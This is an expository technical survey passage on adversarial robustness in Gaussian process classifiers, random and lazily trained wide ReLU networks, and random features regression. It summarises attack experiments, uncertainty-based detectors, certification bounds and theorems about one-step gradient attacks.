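A Gaussian process classifier models a hidden function, called the latent function, and converts its value into a probability with a link function. Class labels are not a function plus Gaussian noise, so the exact posterior is not Gaussian and the regression formulas don't apply directly. In practice, practitioners approximate the posterior by a Gaussian. The Laplace approximation centres this Gaussian on the posterior's peak and matches the curvature there. Expectation propagation (EP) fits the mean and variance to the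 posterior as a whole, not only around its peak. Both methods give a latent mean $\bar m(x)$ and a latent variance $\bar v(x)$ by formulas of the same form as in regression.

The probability of class $+1$ is the average of the link function over the possible latent values. If the link is $G$, the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, the average has a closed form:

$$\pi(x) = G\!\left(\frac{\bar m(x)}{\sqrt{1+\bar v(x)}}\right).$$

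With a latent mean of 2, the probability is 0.98 if the variance is 0 and 0.84 if the variance is 3. More variance moves the probability towards 0.5 but never past it, because the sign of the mean determines which side of 0.5 it is on. With two classes, the classifier therefore makes the same decision as a kernel machine with score $\bar m$, and the RKHS-norm certificate applies to it unchanged. An attacker who only wants a wrong class can ignore the variance, but a confident error requires a large mean of the wrong sign and a variance that isn't too high.

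### Why the variance can miss a small step

In *How Wrong Am I?*, Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017) expected adversarial examples to lie further from the training data than ordinary test inputs, and so to have a higher variance. The variance measures this distance, but in units of the kernel's length scale.

Without noise, the posterior standard deviation is the distance from the input's feature vector to the nearest weighted sum of the training inputs' feature vectors. Moving the input's feature vector changes this distance by at most the length of the move. With a Gaussian kernel of width $\sigma$, a perturbation of $\ell_2$ length $r$ therefore changes the standard deviation by at most $r/\sigma$, and the same bound holds with noise. But the perturbation can change the latent mean by up to $\|\bar m\|\,r/\sigma$, where the norm $\|\bar m\|$ may be far above 1. If the latent mean is steep,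 a perturbation can thus change the predicted class while hardly affecting the standard deviation.

An $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of up to 8/255 on a 784-pixel image changes the standard deviation by at most 0.11 at a length scale of 8, and by at most 0.88 at a length scale of 1. The standard deviation is 1 far from all data, so the variance could change substantially at the shorter length scale.

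The variance also contains almost no information about where the decision boundary is. In the two-point example, with training points at $+1$ and $-1$ and no noise, the variance at the boundary is 0.006 for $\sigma = 3$, 0.35 for $\sigma = 1$ and almost 1 for $\sigma = 0.2$. An attacker can therefore cross the boundary with almost no rise in variance when $\sigma = 3$. When $\sigma = 0.2$, the attacker has to cross a region of high variance, but the variance is back to 0 at $-1$.

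### Attacks that ignore the uncertainty

Grosse and colleagues tested this on four two-class tasks: PDF malware, spam, and the MNIST digits 3 against 8 and 1 against 9. They adapted the one-step gradient attack to the latent mean. With a budget of 0.1 per feature, it gave these accuracies, in per cent:

| Task | Gaussian process, clean | Gaussian process, attacked | Network, clean | Network, attacked |
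|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 8 | 94.4 | 92.6 | 98.6 | 3.6 |
| 1 against 9 | 99.6 | 90.6 | 99.6 | 32.6 |
| Malware | 99.2 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 1.3 |
| Spam | 92.7 | 35.2 | 94.2 | 7.7 |

The Gaussian process looks far more robust than the network on three of the tasks, but a single gradient step is a weak attack on a nonlinear function.

They then built a simple detector. It rejects any input whose latent mean or variance falls outside the range that covers 95% of untouched test inputs. These are the percentages it rejected:

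| Task | Untouched | One step, 0.1 | One step, 0.2 | One step, 0.4 | $\ell_2$ Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 9 | 8.9 | 9.0 | 32.0 | 100 | 0.0 |
| Spam | 8.1 | 44.6 | 100 | 100 | 0.0 |
| 3 against 8 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Malware | 11.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |

The detector worked against large perturbations on the spam data and on the task of telling 1s from 9s. On the digits, it became reliable only when every pixel changed by more than 20% of the brightness range, which a person would notice without a detector. On the spam data, it also caught 97% of the examples from an attack that sets one feature after another to an extreme value.

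On the other two tasks it rejected attacked inputs less often than untouched ones. The latent means may explain this. For untouched images of 3s and 8s, their average size was about $10^{-8}$, so the kernel was probably so narrow that it treated nearly every test image as far from the training data. The variance would then already be near its maximum, and an attack could hardly raise it. The classifier can still be 94% accurate because only the sign of the mean determines the predicted class. For malware, the one-step attack with a budget of 0.2 reduced the average size of the mean from 0.31 to about $10^{-11}$. An acceptance range that covers confident predictions of both classes includes zero, so such files are accepted.

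The last column of the table comes from an attack by Carlini and Wagner, which optimises over many steps to find the smallest perturbation that changes the class. Grosse and colleagues ran it on a neural network trained to imitate a related Gaussian process model, then gave the perturbed examples to the classifier. The classifier's accuracy fell to 53% on 3 against 8, 57% on 1 against 9 and 62% on spam, and the detector rejected none of the examples. Versions of the attack that minimise other norms mostly failed to fool the classifier.

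Grosse and colleagues suggest that $\ell_2$ attacks may suit the Gaussian kernel because it measures similarity by $\ell_2$ distance. The experiment can't settle this, since an example made on a different model may fail just because it stops short of the target's boundary. The detector missed the successful examples because they had barely crossed the boundary, if at all. On the 1-versus-9 task, the average size of the latent mean dropped from 3.5 to 0.18, which corresponds to a probability not far from 0.5. A rule that rejected low-confidence predictions would probably have caught many of these examples.

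### Attacks that aim for confidence and low variance

The obvious next step for an attacker is to get past both checks at once. Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, set up the attack as

$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{confidence}(x+\delta) > 0.95, \quad \bar v(x+\delta) \le \bar v(x),$$

where the confidence is the probability of the wrong class. The adversarial example has to look at least as familiar to the model as the original input did.

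The attacked classifiers were trained on 750 examples from a spam dataset, MNIST digits or FashionMNIST clothes. The attack succeeded on every input, though the confidence often ended at about 0.948. The attack had no limit on perturbation size, so the sizes of the perturbations are more informative than the success rate. The average perturbation per feature was 0.008 on spam, 0.03 on 3 against 8, 0.053 on 1 against 9, and 0.194, a large change, on trousers against ankle boots.

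Without the condition on the variance, the averages were 0.006 on spam, 0.029 on 3 against 8 and 0.053 on 1 against 9, so keeping the variance down made the attack almost no harder on the digits. This is strong evidence against using the variance to detect an attacker who knows about it. It doesn't contradict the earlier detections, because those attacks weren't designed to keep the variance low.

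The same examples also fooled Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights instead of a single setting. These networks often had high confidence and low uncertainty on the examples they got wrong, although the reverse was usually true of their errors on Carlini–Wagner examples. Grosse and colleagues conclude that such uncertainty measures cannot serve as a defence.

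### Short and long length scales

In *Killing Four Birds with one Gaussian Process*, Grosse, Smith and Backes (2018) start from a classifier that is secure by construction. It gives an input the label of a training point only if the input lies within a fixed radius of that point, and otherwise rejects the input. If every input within the radius truly belongs to the training point's class, no adversarial example exists. A Gaussian process behaves like this when it rejects inputs with weak scores and its length scale is so short that the training points have no similarity to one another, but it is then only a nearest-neighbour rule with a cut-off. They prove that any Gaussian process that generalises must classify some inputs that lie outside the radius of every training point, where the guarantee does not hold.

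They trained one classifier with a short length scale and one with a long length scale on each of eight tasks, and the two had similar accuracy in most cases. For distinguishing 3 from 8, length scales of 1 and 8 gave 93.4% and 97.1%. The attacks were crafted on other models, so vanishing gradients in the target cannot explain the results. Short length scales did better against one-step attacks that changed every feature by more than 0.01, and long ones did better against highly optimised attacks, such as the $\ell_2$ Carlini–Wagner attack.

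Grosse and colleagues illustrate the difference with a two-dimensional example. With a long length scale, the classifier stays confident far beyond the training data, so a single large step can overshoot the other class and still produce a confident wrong answer. With a short length scale, the boundary is irregular, and a careful search finds where it passes close to the input.

They also let the classifier reject inputs that scored zero. This had no effect at long length scales and mostly helped at short ones, but it could greatly reduce accuracy. On Drebin, a collection of Android apps, the short-scale classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 54%. Apparently about 40% of the apps were so far from the training data that the classifier had been giving them a default label, which was usually right. Allowing rejection also removed some of the long-scale classifiers' advantage. In these results,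 changing the length scale mainly changed which attacks worked.

### Bounding the class probability over a region

All this evidence comes from attacks, which can miss adversarial examples. Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes*, compute the lowest and highest class probabilities that the model gives anywhere in a region around an input. Patanè, Blaas and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes*, extend the method to more kernels and link functions.

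The region is a box, as for an $\ell_\infty$ attacker. The first step bounds the latent mean over the box. A Gaussian kernel value is a convex function of the squared distance $q_i(x) = \|x-x_i\|^2$, so over the box it lies above any tangent line and below the chord that joins its two end values. Using the tangent for training points with positive weights and the chord for those with negative weights gives a lower bound of the form

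$$\bar m(x) \ \ge\ a + \sum_{i=1}^n b_i\, q_i(x).$$

Each coordinate of $x$ appears in a separate quadratic term, so one can minimise the right-hand side exactly, one coordinate at a time. This minimisation uses the same $x$ in every term, whereas the simple box search for kernel machines computes the worst case for each kernel value separately.

The second step bounds the variance. The upper bound comes from a convex quadratic programme, which standard software can solve. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, so the method uses a looser lower bound, computed by solving $2n+1$ linear programmes.

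The third step combines the ranges of the mean and variance to bound the probability. The probability rises with the mean, and it falls with the variance when the mean is positive. If the mean lies between 0.5 and 2 and the variance between 0.2 and 1, the probability is at least $G(0.5/\sqrt{2}) = 0.64$ and at most $G(2/\sqrt{1.2}) = 0.97$. For link functions without a closed form, Blaas and colleagues divide the range of latent values into intervals and bound the probability mass in each. Patanè and colleagues prove that with the logistic link, the probability reaches its extremes at the same combinations of mean and variance.

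The bounds may be loose, so the method also evaluates the classifier at a few points inside the box. The true minimum lies between the lower bound and the smallest probability found. If the gap is too wide, the algorithm repeatedly splits the box, as in the exact search for small kernel machines, each time continuing with the piece that has the lowest bound. Smaller boxes give tighter bounds, and Blaas and colleagues prove that the algorithm reaches any desired precision after a finite number of splits. The bounds are still valid if the algorithm stops early.

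For an input in class $+1$, a lower bound above 0.5 on the predicted probability of that class proves that the box contains no adversarial example. Any point in the box where this probability is below 0.5 is an adversarial example. In a two-class problem, the predicted class depends only on the sign of the mean. The variance bounds, which take a lot of computation, are needed to bound the classifier's confidence.

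### What the bounds found

Blaas and colleagues compared their method with the one-step attack on individual inputs from a two-dimensional synthetic dataset, from spam data reduced to 11 features, and from MNIST 3s and 8s at 14 by 14 pixels, where they allowed changes to at most ten selected pixels. Their method found adversarial examples in every case they show. The one-step attack succeeded on spam, where the model was almost linear near the input. It failed on the synthetic input however large a change was allowed, because the gradient pointed away from the boundary. It also failed on both digit images, even when the selected pixels could take any value.

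An exact search therefore confirms that a gradient attack can miss adversarial examples on a fixed-kernel model. This evidence covers only the one-step attack on a handful of inputs, so it doesn't show how often PGD would fail.

The main limit on these methods is the number of pixels allowed to change. On a laptop, when each pixel could change by up to 0.25 in either direction, the average running time rose from under 5 seconds for a few pixels to almost 250 seconds for more than seven. With a limit of 0.125, ten pixels took only a few seconds. The worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of pixels allowed to change and with the number of classes, so these methods cannot certify a whole image against perturbations of a realistic size.

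Blaas and colleagues also measured how much the class probability could vary within a region around each of 50 test inputs per dataset. On the synthetic data and the digits, it varied about five times less with EP than with the Laplace approximation. On spam the difference was small. They compared both approximations with a long run of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that serves as the reference for the true posterior:

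| Distance from the reference posterior | Laplace | EP |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1.04 | 0.14 |
| Spam | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 3 against 8 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

The more accurate approximation gave the more robust model on every dataset, and the gap in robustness was smallest where the gap in accuracy was smallest. But the comparison covers only two methods and three datasets. The kernel settings probably differed too, because training tunes them using the approximate posterior. Small variation in probability also doesn't show that the decision boundary is far away, since a model that always output 0.5 would have no variation.

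Patanè and colleagues found the same advantage for EP on FashionMNIST shirts. They also tested sparse approximations, which summarise the training set with a few hundred inducing points. Under two of the three approximations, robustness generally improved as the training set grew from 250 to 7,500 images, except where one of them ran into numerical problems. Approximation errors in the robustness bounds can't explain this trend, because the algorithm refines the bounds to a fixed precision, but such errors may explain the opposite trend in Ranzato and Zanella's SVM tests.

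Patanè and colleagues interpret the advantage of EP as support for a theory by Carbone and colleagues (2020) that the posterior of a very large Bayesian neural network is robust to adversarial attacks in a suitable limit. The connection is natural because infinitely wide Bayesian networks are Gaussian processes. But Gaussian processes are not immune in general, since the attack on confidence and variance fooled them easily.

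Applying the bounds to an infinitely wide ReLU network would take some extra work. They require a kernel that depends on the two inputs through a single sum over coordinates, such as the squared distance, but the ReLU kernel depends on both the inputs' lengths and the angle between them. Patanè and colleagues also cover a family of spectral kernels that can approximate any covariance function, so the bounds could be applied to a spectral approximation of the ReLU kernel.

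### A bound for the whole input domain

Smith, Grosse and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification*, look for a guarantee that covers every possible input, rather than a certificate around a single input. No such guarantee can rule out all errors, because some inputs lie right next to the decision boundary. They therefore ask how many features an attacker must change, by any amount, to turn a confident prediction of one class into a confident prediction of the other.

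They call a prediction confident if its latent mean is below the 5th or above the 95th percentile of the training points' latent means. If the two classes are equally common and well separated, only the most confident tenth of each class qualifies, so the bound doesn't cover a typical input.

The algorithm bounds how far the latent mean can rise when one feature changes and the others stay fixed, for any starting input. A Gaussian kernel is a product of one factor per feature, so changing one feature alters only one factor. The algorithm cuts the feature's range into slices and, for every pair of starting and ending slices, calculates the most that each training point's term could rise. This leaves a weighted sum of Gaussians in the other features, and the algorithm bounds its peak. The sum of the largest single-feature bounds limits how far an attacker can raise the latent mean by changing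 several features. The algorithm ignores the variance because extra uncertainty only makes a confident error harder to reach.

In a three-dimensional example, the two thresholds were 3.97 apart. Changing two features could raise the mean by at most 3.94, so an attacker had to change all three. The largest increase found in a million random changes to two features was 3.49, which suggests that the bound of 3.94 was fairly tight.

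For MNIST 0s and 1s at full resolution, with 1,000 training images and only four inducing points, Smith and colleagues obtained these guarantees:

| Length scale | Accuracy | Pixels an attacker must change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 90.5% | 15 |
| 10 | 100% | 76 |
| 22 | 100% | 44 |
| 46 | 99.0% | 58 |

Harder tasks gave much weaker results. For distinguishing 3s from 5s in 8-by-8-pixel images, the guarantee was three pixels at just over 80% accuracy, compared with two pixels at about 70% for logistic regression. On spam, changing a single feature might be enough for a successful attack on either model. The bound gets looser as the number of training or inducing points grows. In another test on 3s and 5s, increasing the inducing points from two to five raised accuracy from 78% to over 90% but reduced the guarantee from three pixels to two.

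For one classifier that distinguished 0s from 1s, Smith and colleagues also attacked all 470 confidently classified test images. The standard method of pushing the most sensitive pixels to their extremes often failed, because it moved the image so far from the training data that the latent mean returned to zero. Searching along each pixel's range worked better and found images where changing five pixels was enough. The guarantee for this classifier was that at least three pixels must change, so the true minimum is between three and five.

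A guarantee based on the number of changed pixels suits attacks such as putting a sticker on a road sign. It gives little protection against faint patterns, because changing all 784 pixels by 0.03 exceeds even the 76-pixel guarantee.

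## Random and lazily trained wide networks: one gradient step is enough

The apparent robustness of a kernel machine or Gaussian process depends heavily on the dataset, the length scale and the attack. But for wide neural networks whose weights are random, or stay very close to their random start, theorems show that one small gradient step on the input changes the predicted class with high probability, whatever the data. The reason is easiest to see in a linear model.

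### A random linear classifier

Let $f(x) = \langle w, x\rangle$, where the input $x$ has length 1 and the $d$ weights are independent draws from a standard Gaussian. The score $f(x)$ is then a standard Gaussian variable, so its size is usually around 1, however many coordinates the input has. The gradient is $w$, which has length about $\sqrt d$. A step of length $|f(x)|/\|w\|$ brings the score to zero if it goes against the gradient when the score is positive and along it when the score is negative. The attacker therefore only has to move the input by about $1/\sqrt d$ of its length.

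This comes to 0.036 for a 784-pixel greyscale image and 0.018 for a small colour image with 3,072 coordinates. If the typical brightness is 0.5, the average change per coordinate is about 4.6/255 in the greyscale image and 2.3/255 in the colour image.

The step is so short because the random weights are independent of the input. The score is a sum of $d$ terms with random signs, which mostly cancel, but the attacker chooses the sign of each change so that their effects add up. If the weights pointed along $x$ instead, the score would be as large as the gradient, and the attacker would have to move the input by its full length.

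The same argument works for a nonlinear function if the gradient changes little along the step. If it changes by at most half its initial length, the score falls at least half as fast as the linear approximation predicts, so a step slightly more than twice as long is enough.

### Random networks

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*, proved the first such result for networks, for random ReLU networks in which every layer is much narrower than the one before. The gradient of such a network is the product of its weight matrices, with the columns for inactive units set to zero. Because the layers narrow, this product cannot become small anywhere near the input, even when many units are inactive. An attacker who follows the gradient in tiny steps therefore lowers the score at a steady rate, and the score crosses zero within a relative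 distance of about $1/\sqrt d$, up to logarithmic factors.

An older, geometric explanation is that for some high-dimensional input distributions, most inputs lie close to the decision boundary of any classifier that divides the space into sizeable classes. Daniely and Schacham argue that such cases are less interesting, since people classify images without suffering from adversarial examples. Their theorem instead depends on the network's weights and holds for any input distribution, including those for which a robust classifier exists.

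Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that one step is enough in a random network with a single hidden layer. For inputs of length 1, the score is of order 1 and the gradient of order $\sqrt d$, as in the linear model. If the activation is smooth, the gradient changes by only about 1 over a step of length $1/\sqrt d$, ignoring logarithms.

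ReLU networks are harder to analyse because the gradient jumps whenever a hidden unit switches on or off, but few units switch. At $d = 784$, a step of length 0.036 at right angles to the input turns the input by 0.036 radians, which switches about 1.1% of randomly weighted units. The proof is difficult because the attacker's direction depends on the weights, so it has to cover every direction at once.

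Bubeck and colleagues also note that in the ReLU case a single direction, up to its sign, works for almost every input. The slope of a ReLU is either 0 or 1, so the gradient is half a fixed vector plus half a vector that depends on the input. In a wide random network, these two vectors are about equally long and almost perpendicular. A step along the fixed vector therefore needs to be only about 1.4 times as long as a step along the gradient.

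Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the one-step result to any fixed number of layers, though the constants grow exponentially with depth. They also found that if the depth grows as a suitable power of $d$, a random ReLU network can compute an almost constant function and so have no adversarial examples.

These one-step proofs all need an upper bound on the width because they rely on checking the gradient on a grid of points around the input, and the grid must become finer as the number of hidden units grows. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, avoid the grid by considering only the line along which the attacker moves. They work out how the scores at the two ends of this line vary together. This requires no upper bound on the width, so their result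 also covers the infinite-width limit, in which a random network is a Gaussian process.

| Result | Layers | Activation | Width | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Any fixed number | ReLU | Each layer a vanishing fraction of the one before | Many tiny steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Two | Smooth | Subexponential in $d$ | One step |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Two | ReLU | From about $d\log^2 d$ to $\exp(d^{0.24})$ | One step |
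| Bartlett and colleagues | Any fixed number | ReLU | Widest layer subexponential in the narrowest | One step |
| Montanari and Wu | Two or more | Almost any continuous function | Any width that grows with $d$ | One step |

More recently, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) has taken this line of work to convolutional networks.

However, a random network has learned nothing, so its predictions are no better than guesses, and the same is true of a function drawn from a Gaussian process prior. Small input perturbations might be much less effective against a trained network, since training can align the weights with the inputs. Daniely and Schacham used gradient descent to attack trained networks that separated even from odd MNIST digits. They rescaled the images to a Euclidean norm of 28, and most of the 1,000 they attacked had an adversarial example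 within a distance of a few units. But those networks had only 100 neurons in each hidden layer, and their training did not constrain the weights to stay near their random initial values.

### Training that stays near the start

Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, extended the one-step result to trained networks. They consider a network with one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU units,

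$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{s=1}^m a_s \max(0, \langle w_s, x\rangle),$$

with inputs of length 1. Each $a_s$ is a random sign that never changes, and each $w_s$ starts as a vector $w_{s,0}$ of $d$ independent standard Gaussian draws. The network counts as lazily trained if every hidden unit satisfies

$$\|w_s - w_{s,0}\|_2 \le \frac{C_0}{\sqrt m}$$

for some constant $C_0$. With $m = 100{,}000$, $d = 784$ and $C_0 = 10$, a weight vector of length 28 can move by at most 0.03, or about 0.1%. All these tiny movements can still add up. Each unit's contribution can change by $C_0/m$, so together the $m$ units can change the score by as much as $C_0$, which is plenty to fit labels of $\pm1$.

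The theorem states that for any given input, with probability at least $1-\gamma$ over the random initialization, one gradient step of length $O(1/\sqrt d)$ flips the sign of the score. This holds simultaneously for every network in the ball, so the training method makes no difference, and even adversarial training cannot help, as long as the weights stay in the ball.

The proof follows the linear argument. The score is the sum of a random initial score of order 1 and a change of at most $C_0$, so its absolute value is at most $2\sqrt{\ln(2/\gamma)} + C_0$.

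The gradient, however, remains large. Its initial length is about $\sqrt{d/2}$. Moving the weights changes it directly by at most $C_0$ and indirectly by switching units on or off, but a unit can switch only if its initial input was within $C_0/\sqrt m$ of zero. In the example above, with $\gamma = 0.05$, this limits switching to about 3.5% of the units. For large enough $m$, the gradient's length stays above $\sqrt d/4$.

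Finally, the gradient must be nearly constant everywhere the step can reach. This is the hardest part, because the attacker can move the input while training moves the weights, and both can switch units. Wang and colleagues bound the number of switching units in much the same way, then use a grid as Bubeck and colleagues did.

From this they conclude that every network in the ball has a robust error of at least 0.9, with probability at least $1-10\gamma$. The true labels are irrelevant here. If the attacker can flip the sign, then the prediction before the step or after it must be wrong. On average over random starts, the attack fails on at most a share $\gamma$ of inputs, so the chance that it fails on more than a tenth of them is at most $10\gamma$. (The printed proof takes the largest robust error in the ball where it needs the smallest, but the same argument works for the smallest.)

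### Zeros and ones

Wang and colleagues ran experiments on MNIST images of 0s and 1s, resized to between 25 and 784 pixels. They trained networks with 1,000 to 100,000 hidden units by ordinary gradient descent and stopped if any unit left the ball. All the networks had a test error below 1%. For each test image, they then searched for the shortest step along the gradient that changed the prediction. The length of this step relative to the image's length shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$, as the theorem predicts, and grew when they allowed a larger $C_0$.

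They also ran adversarial training, pulling the weights back into the ball after each update. With 1,000 hidden units and $C_0 = 10$, the networks resisted PGD up to a perturbation of about $5/\sqrt d$, and just beyond that their robust accuracy fell to zero. The threshold again scales as predicted, but the factor of 5 matters because, at 784 pixels, it puts the threshold at 0.18 of the image's $\ell_2$ norm. For a typical MNIST digit, this is an $\ell_2$ distance of about 1.7, roughly twice the maximum for an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of 8/255.

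In another test, Wang and colleagues fixed the budget at 0.2 and varied how far the weights could move. Robust accuracy jumped from near zero to complete robustness against PGD once the allowed movement passed about $25/\sqrt m$. They take this as a sign that robustness may require leaving the lazy regime. But training that moves the weights by at most $25/\sqrt m$ is still lazy by their definition, with $C_0 = 25$, and this limit tends to zero as the width grows. At 1,000 hidden units it is 0.79, less than 3% of a weight vector's length. The experiment is at least as consistent with the view that lazily trained networks can be robust on this task if $C_0$ is large enough.

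### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem requires a width between $d^{2.4}$ and $\exp(d^{0.24})$, up to constants that Wang and colleagues do not calculate. If these constants are 1, no width works for 784-pixel images, because the lower limit is 8.8 million hidden units and the upper limit is 141. The two limits do not meet until $d$ reaches about 3 million, where the width has to be about $3 \times 10^{15}$. Different constants would change these numbers, but no real image classifier is anywhere near that wide.

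The limits probably come from the proof rather than the networks, since the experiments far outside them still show the predicted scaling, and Montanari and Wu removed the upper limit on width for random networks. But for any fixed $d$ the theorem excludes infinite width, so it does not apply to the NTK limit, which Hou and colleagues analyse directly.

The bounds on the score and the gradient are also loose at realistic sizes. With $C_0 = 10$, $\gamma = 0.05$ and 784 pixels, they allow a score as large as 13.8 and a gradient norm as small as 7. Even if the gradient stayed constant, the step would have to be nearly twice as long as the image for these bounds to guarantee success.

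A more basic limitation is that the large gradient comes from the random initial function, which training in the ball leaves almost untouched. Consider again a linear model, with one class at a unit vector $u$, the other at $-u$, and weights $w_0 + Cu$. Here $w_0$ is the random start and $Cu$ is what training has added, so $C$ plays the role of $C_0$. Without $w_0$, the boundary is halfway between the classes, at a distance of 1 from each. With $w_0$, and ignoring its small effect on the score, the distance is about

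$$\frac{C}{\sqrt{d + C^2}}.$$

| $C$ | Distance at $d = 784$ with the random start | Distance without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 1 |
| 28 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 1 |

In every row, the learned part of the network is perfectly robust, and the fragility comes entirely from random weights that training never removed. With a larger $C$, the learned part outweighs these random weights, and for any fixed $d$ training can still be lazy if the network is wide enough. Robustness and lazy training therefore conflict when $C_0$ stays fixed as $d$ grows.

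Hou and colleagues remove the initial function altogether by subtracting one copy of the network from an identical one. The initial gradient is then also zero, so the proof's lower bound on the gradient no longer holds. The network might still be fragile for other reasons, but this theorem doesn't show that it is.

Wang and colleagues show that a network can be fragile without learning features, but they show it for a kernel machine with a random function added, and the random function makes the gradient large. Ordinary kernel regression with the neural tangent kernel corresponds to a network whose output starts at zero, so it has no such random function and the theorem does not cover it.

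### Do robust networks exist near the start?

Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) had seemingly reached the opposite conclusion in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*. They proved that adversarial training gets a very wide network within any chosen $\epsilon$ of the lowest robust training loss available near its random start. This is useful only if that lowest loss is small, so they assume that the RKHS of the neural tangent kernel contains a robust function, one that nearly matches the right label at every allowed perturbation of every training input. They then show that a wide enough network close to its start can approximate this function.

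Wang and colleagues reply that the assumption may be wrong because no robust classifier exists in the lazy regime. They add that their own result is about test inputs, whereas Gao and colleagues bound the robust loss only on training inputs.

The point about training inputs is fair. As Hou and colleagues note, Fu and Wang showed in 2025 that prolonged adversarial training eventually worsens robustness, so a low robust training loss is weak evidence of robustness. The challenge to the assumption is less convincing, because two differences between the papers are enough to explain their apparent disagreement.

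Gao and colleagues pair their hidden units so that the network starts at zero, which they describe as a technical convenience. Wang and colleagues list this difference as "potentially unimportant", but their bound on the gradient depends on it. Gao and colleagues also let the radius of the ball depend on the data, the perturbation budget and $\epsilon$. The radius may grow exponentially with $d$, and the required width grows with the fourth power of the radius. A fixed $C_0$ rules out such growth. The two theorems are therefore compatible, although the required width could be far too large for any real network.

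Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, prove what Gao and colleagues assume, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and well-separated training data. They start from a polynomial $q$ whose value is close to 1 for arguments near 1 and close to 0 for the rest, and use it to build a robust function explicitly:

$$g(x) = \sum_{j=1}^n q(\langle x, x_j\rangle)\, y_j.$$

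Near each training input, only that input's term matters, so the function stays close to the correct label. The polynomial's degree is low enough that a network near its initialization can reproduce $g$.

If the training inputs are at least $\Delta$ apart and the $\ell_2$ budget is $\rho$, the required width is polynomial in $d$ and in $(n/\epsilon)^{1/\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is now $\Delta(\Delta - 2\rho)$. For random inputs $\Delta$ is about 1.22, so with $\rho = 0.05$ the exponent $1/\gamma$ is about 0.7. If two training inputs are 0.3 apart, the exponent rises to about 17.

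The one-step attack result need not apply to this network, even though it does not start at exactly zero, because its output weights are much smaller than those in Wang and colleagues' network. Its initial score is of order $m^{-1/3}$ and shrinks as the width grows, whereas theirs stays of order 1. Multiplying the output by $m^{1/3}$ puts the two networks on the same scale without changing any prediction. On that scale, Zhang and colleagues allow a $C_0$ that grows like $m^{1/3}$, so their robust network can lie outside any ball with a fixed $C_0$. A network near its starting point can therefore be robust when the learned function is large compared with the initial one, as in the linear example.

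### Width, depth and the scale of the starting weights

The scale of the start also matters for interpreting Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*. They ask how width, depth and initialisation affect the average change in a network's output when a random perturbation moves the input. In a lazily trained ReLU network with $L$ layers, $m$ units per hidden layer and $o$ outputs, the average change per unit of perturbation is at most of order

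$$\sqrt{\frac{L^3m}{d}}\; e^{-m/L^3} + \sqrt{\frac{o}{d}}$$

under He initialisation, which keeps signals at about the same size from layer to layer. With ten layers, the first term rises until the width reaches 500 and then falls. At a width of 10,000 it is negligible, and neither width nor depth makes any further difference to the bound. For narrower networks, greater depth raises it.

On MNIST, Zhu and colleagues measured the same pattern in networks with 16 to 16,384 units per layer. The average change rose with width and then fell, and it increased with depth. These measurements are needed because a rising upper bound does not prove that robustness gets worse.

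Random perturbations are a poor substitute for an attack, though. On a linear function with 784 inputs, a random perturbation typically changes the score only 1/28 as much as the worst perturbation of the same length. The measure also doesn't account for the size of the score. Multiplying a network's output by 0.1 would reduce the measure tenfold, but every adversarial example would still work.

This complicates the finding that depth improves robustness under LeCun initialisation, which uses half the variance. In a ReLU network without offsets, halving the variance of one layer's weights multiplies the output by 0.71. The bound is therefore multiplied by $0.71^{L-2}$, or 1/16 for ten layers. This does not make an untrained network more robust, because the score and its gradient shrink by the same factor and the decision boundary does not move. After training, part of the improvement may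 be real, because the labels fix the size of the final scores and a smaller initial function disturbs them less.

Zhu and colleagues also compared lazy and non-lazy training in two-layer networks and found the non-lazy networks significantly more stable. To get non-lazy training, they drew the starting weights with a standard deviation of $1/m^2$. This lets the network learn features, but it also makes the initial function nearly zero, so either change could explain the improvement. Separating the two effects requires comparing against a lazily trained network whose initial function is also zero.

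## Random features regression: how model size affects robustness

A random features model trains only its output weights, and these can start at zero, so the trained model contains no random initial function that would make it fragile. Its size is also easy to vary, because one can add features without changing the data or the training method. It is therefore convenient for studying whether having more parameters than training examples, as most deep networks do, makes a classifier easier or harder to attack.

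### The proportional limit

Classical statistics fixes the input dimension $d$ and lets the number of examples $n$ grow, so the estimation error goes to zero. This approximation is poor for 60,000 images of 784 pixels, because there are only about 77 examples per dimension and the model may have as many features as there are images. In the proportional limit, $n$, $d$ and the number of features $m$ instead all go to infinity while the ratios $n/d$ and $m/d$ stay fixed.

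In ordinary least squares with independent Gaussian inputs and label noise of variance $\tau^2$, for example, estimation error adds $\tau^2 d/(n-d-1)$ to the expected test error. With $n = 300$ and $d = 100$ this is $0.503\,\tau^2$, and with both numbers ten times larger it is $0.500\,\tau^2$. As $n$ and $d$ grow in proportion, the error approaches a value that depends only on $n/d$ for a given $\tau^2$, and it varies less from one dataset to another. One can therefore calculate exact error curves in this limit, whereas most learning theory gives only upper bounds.

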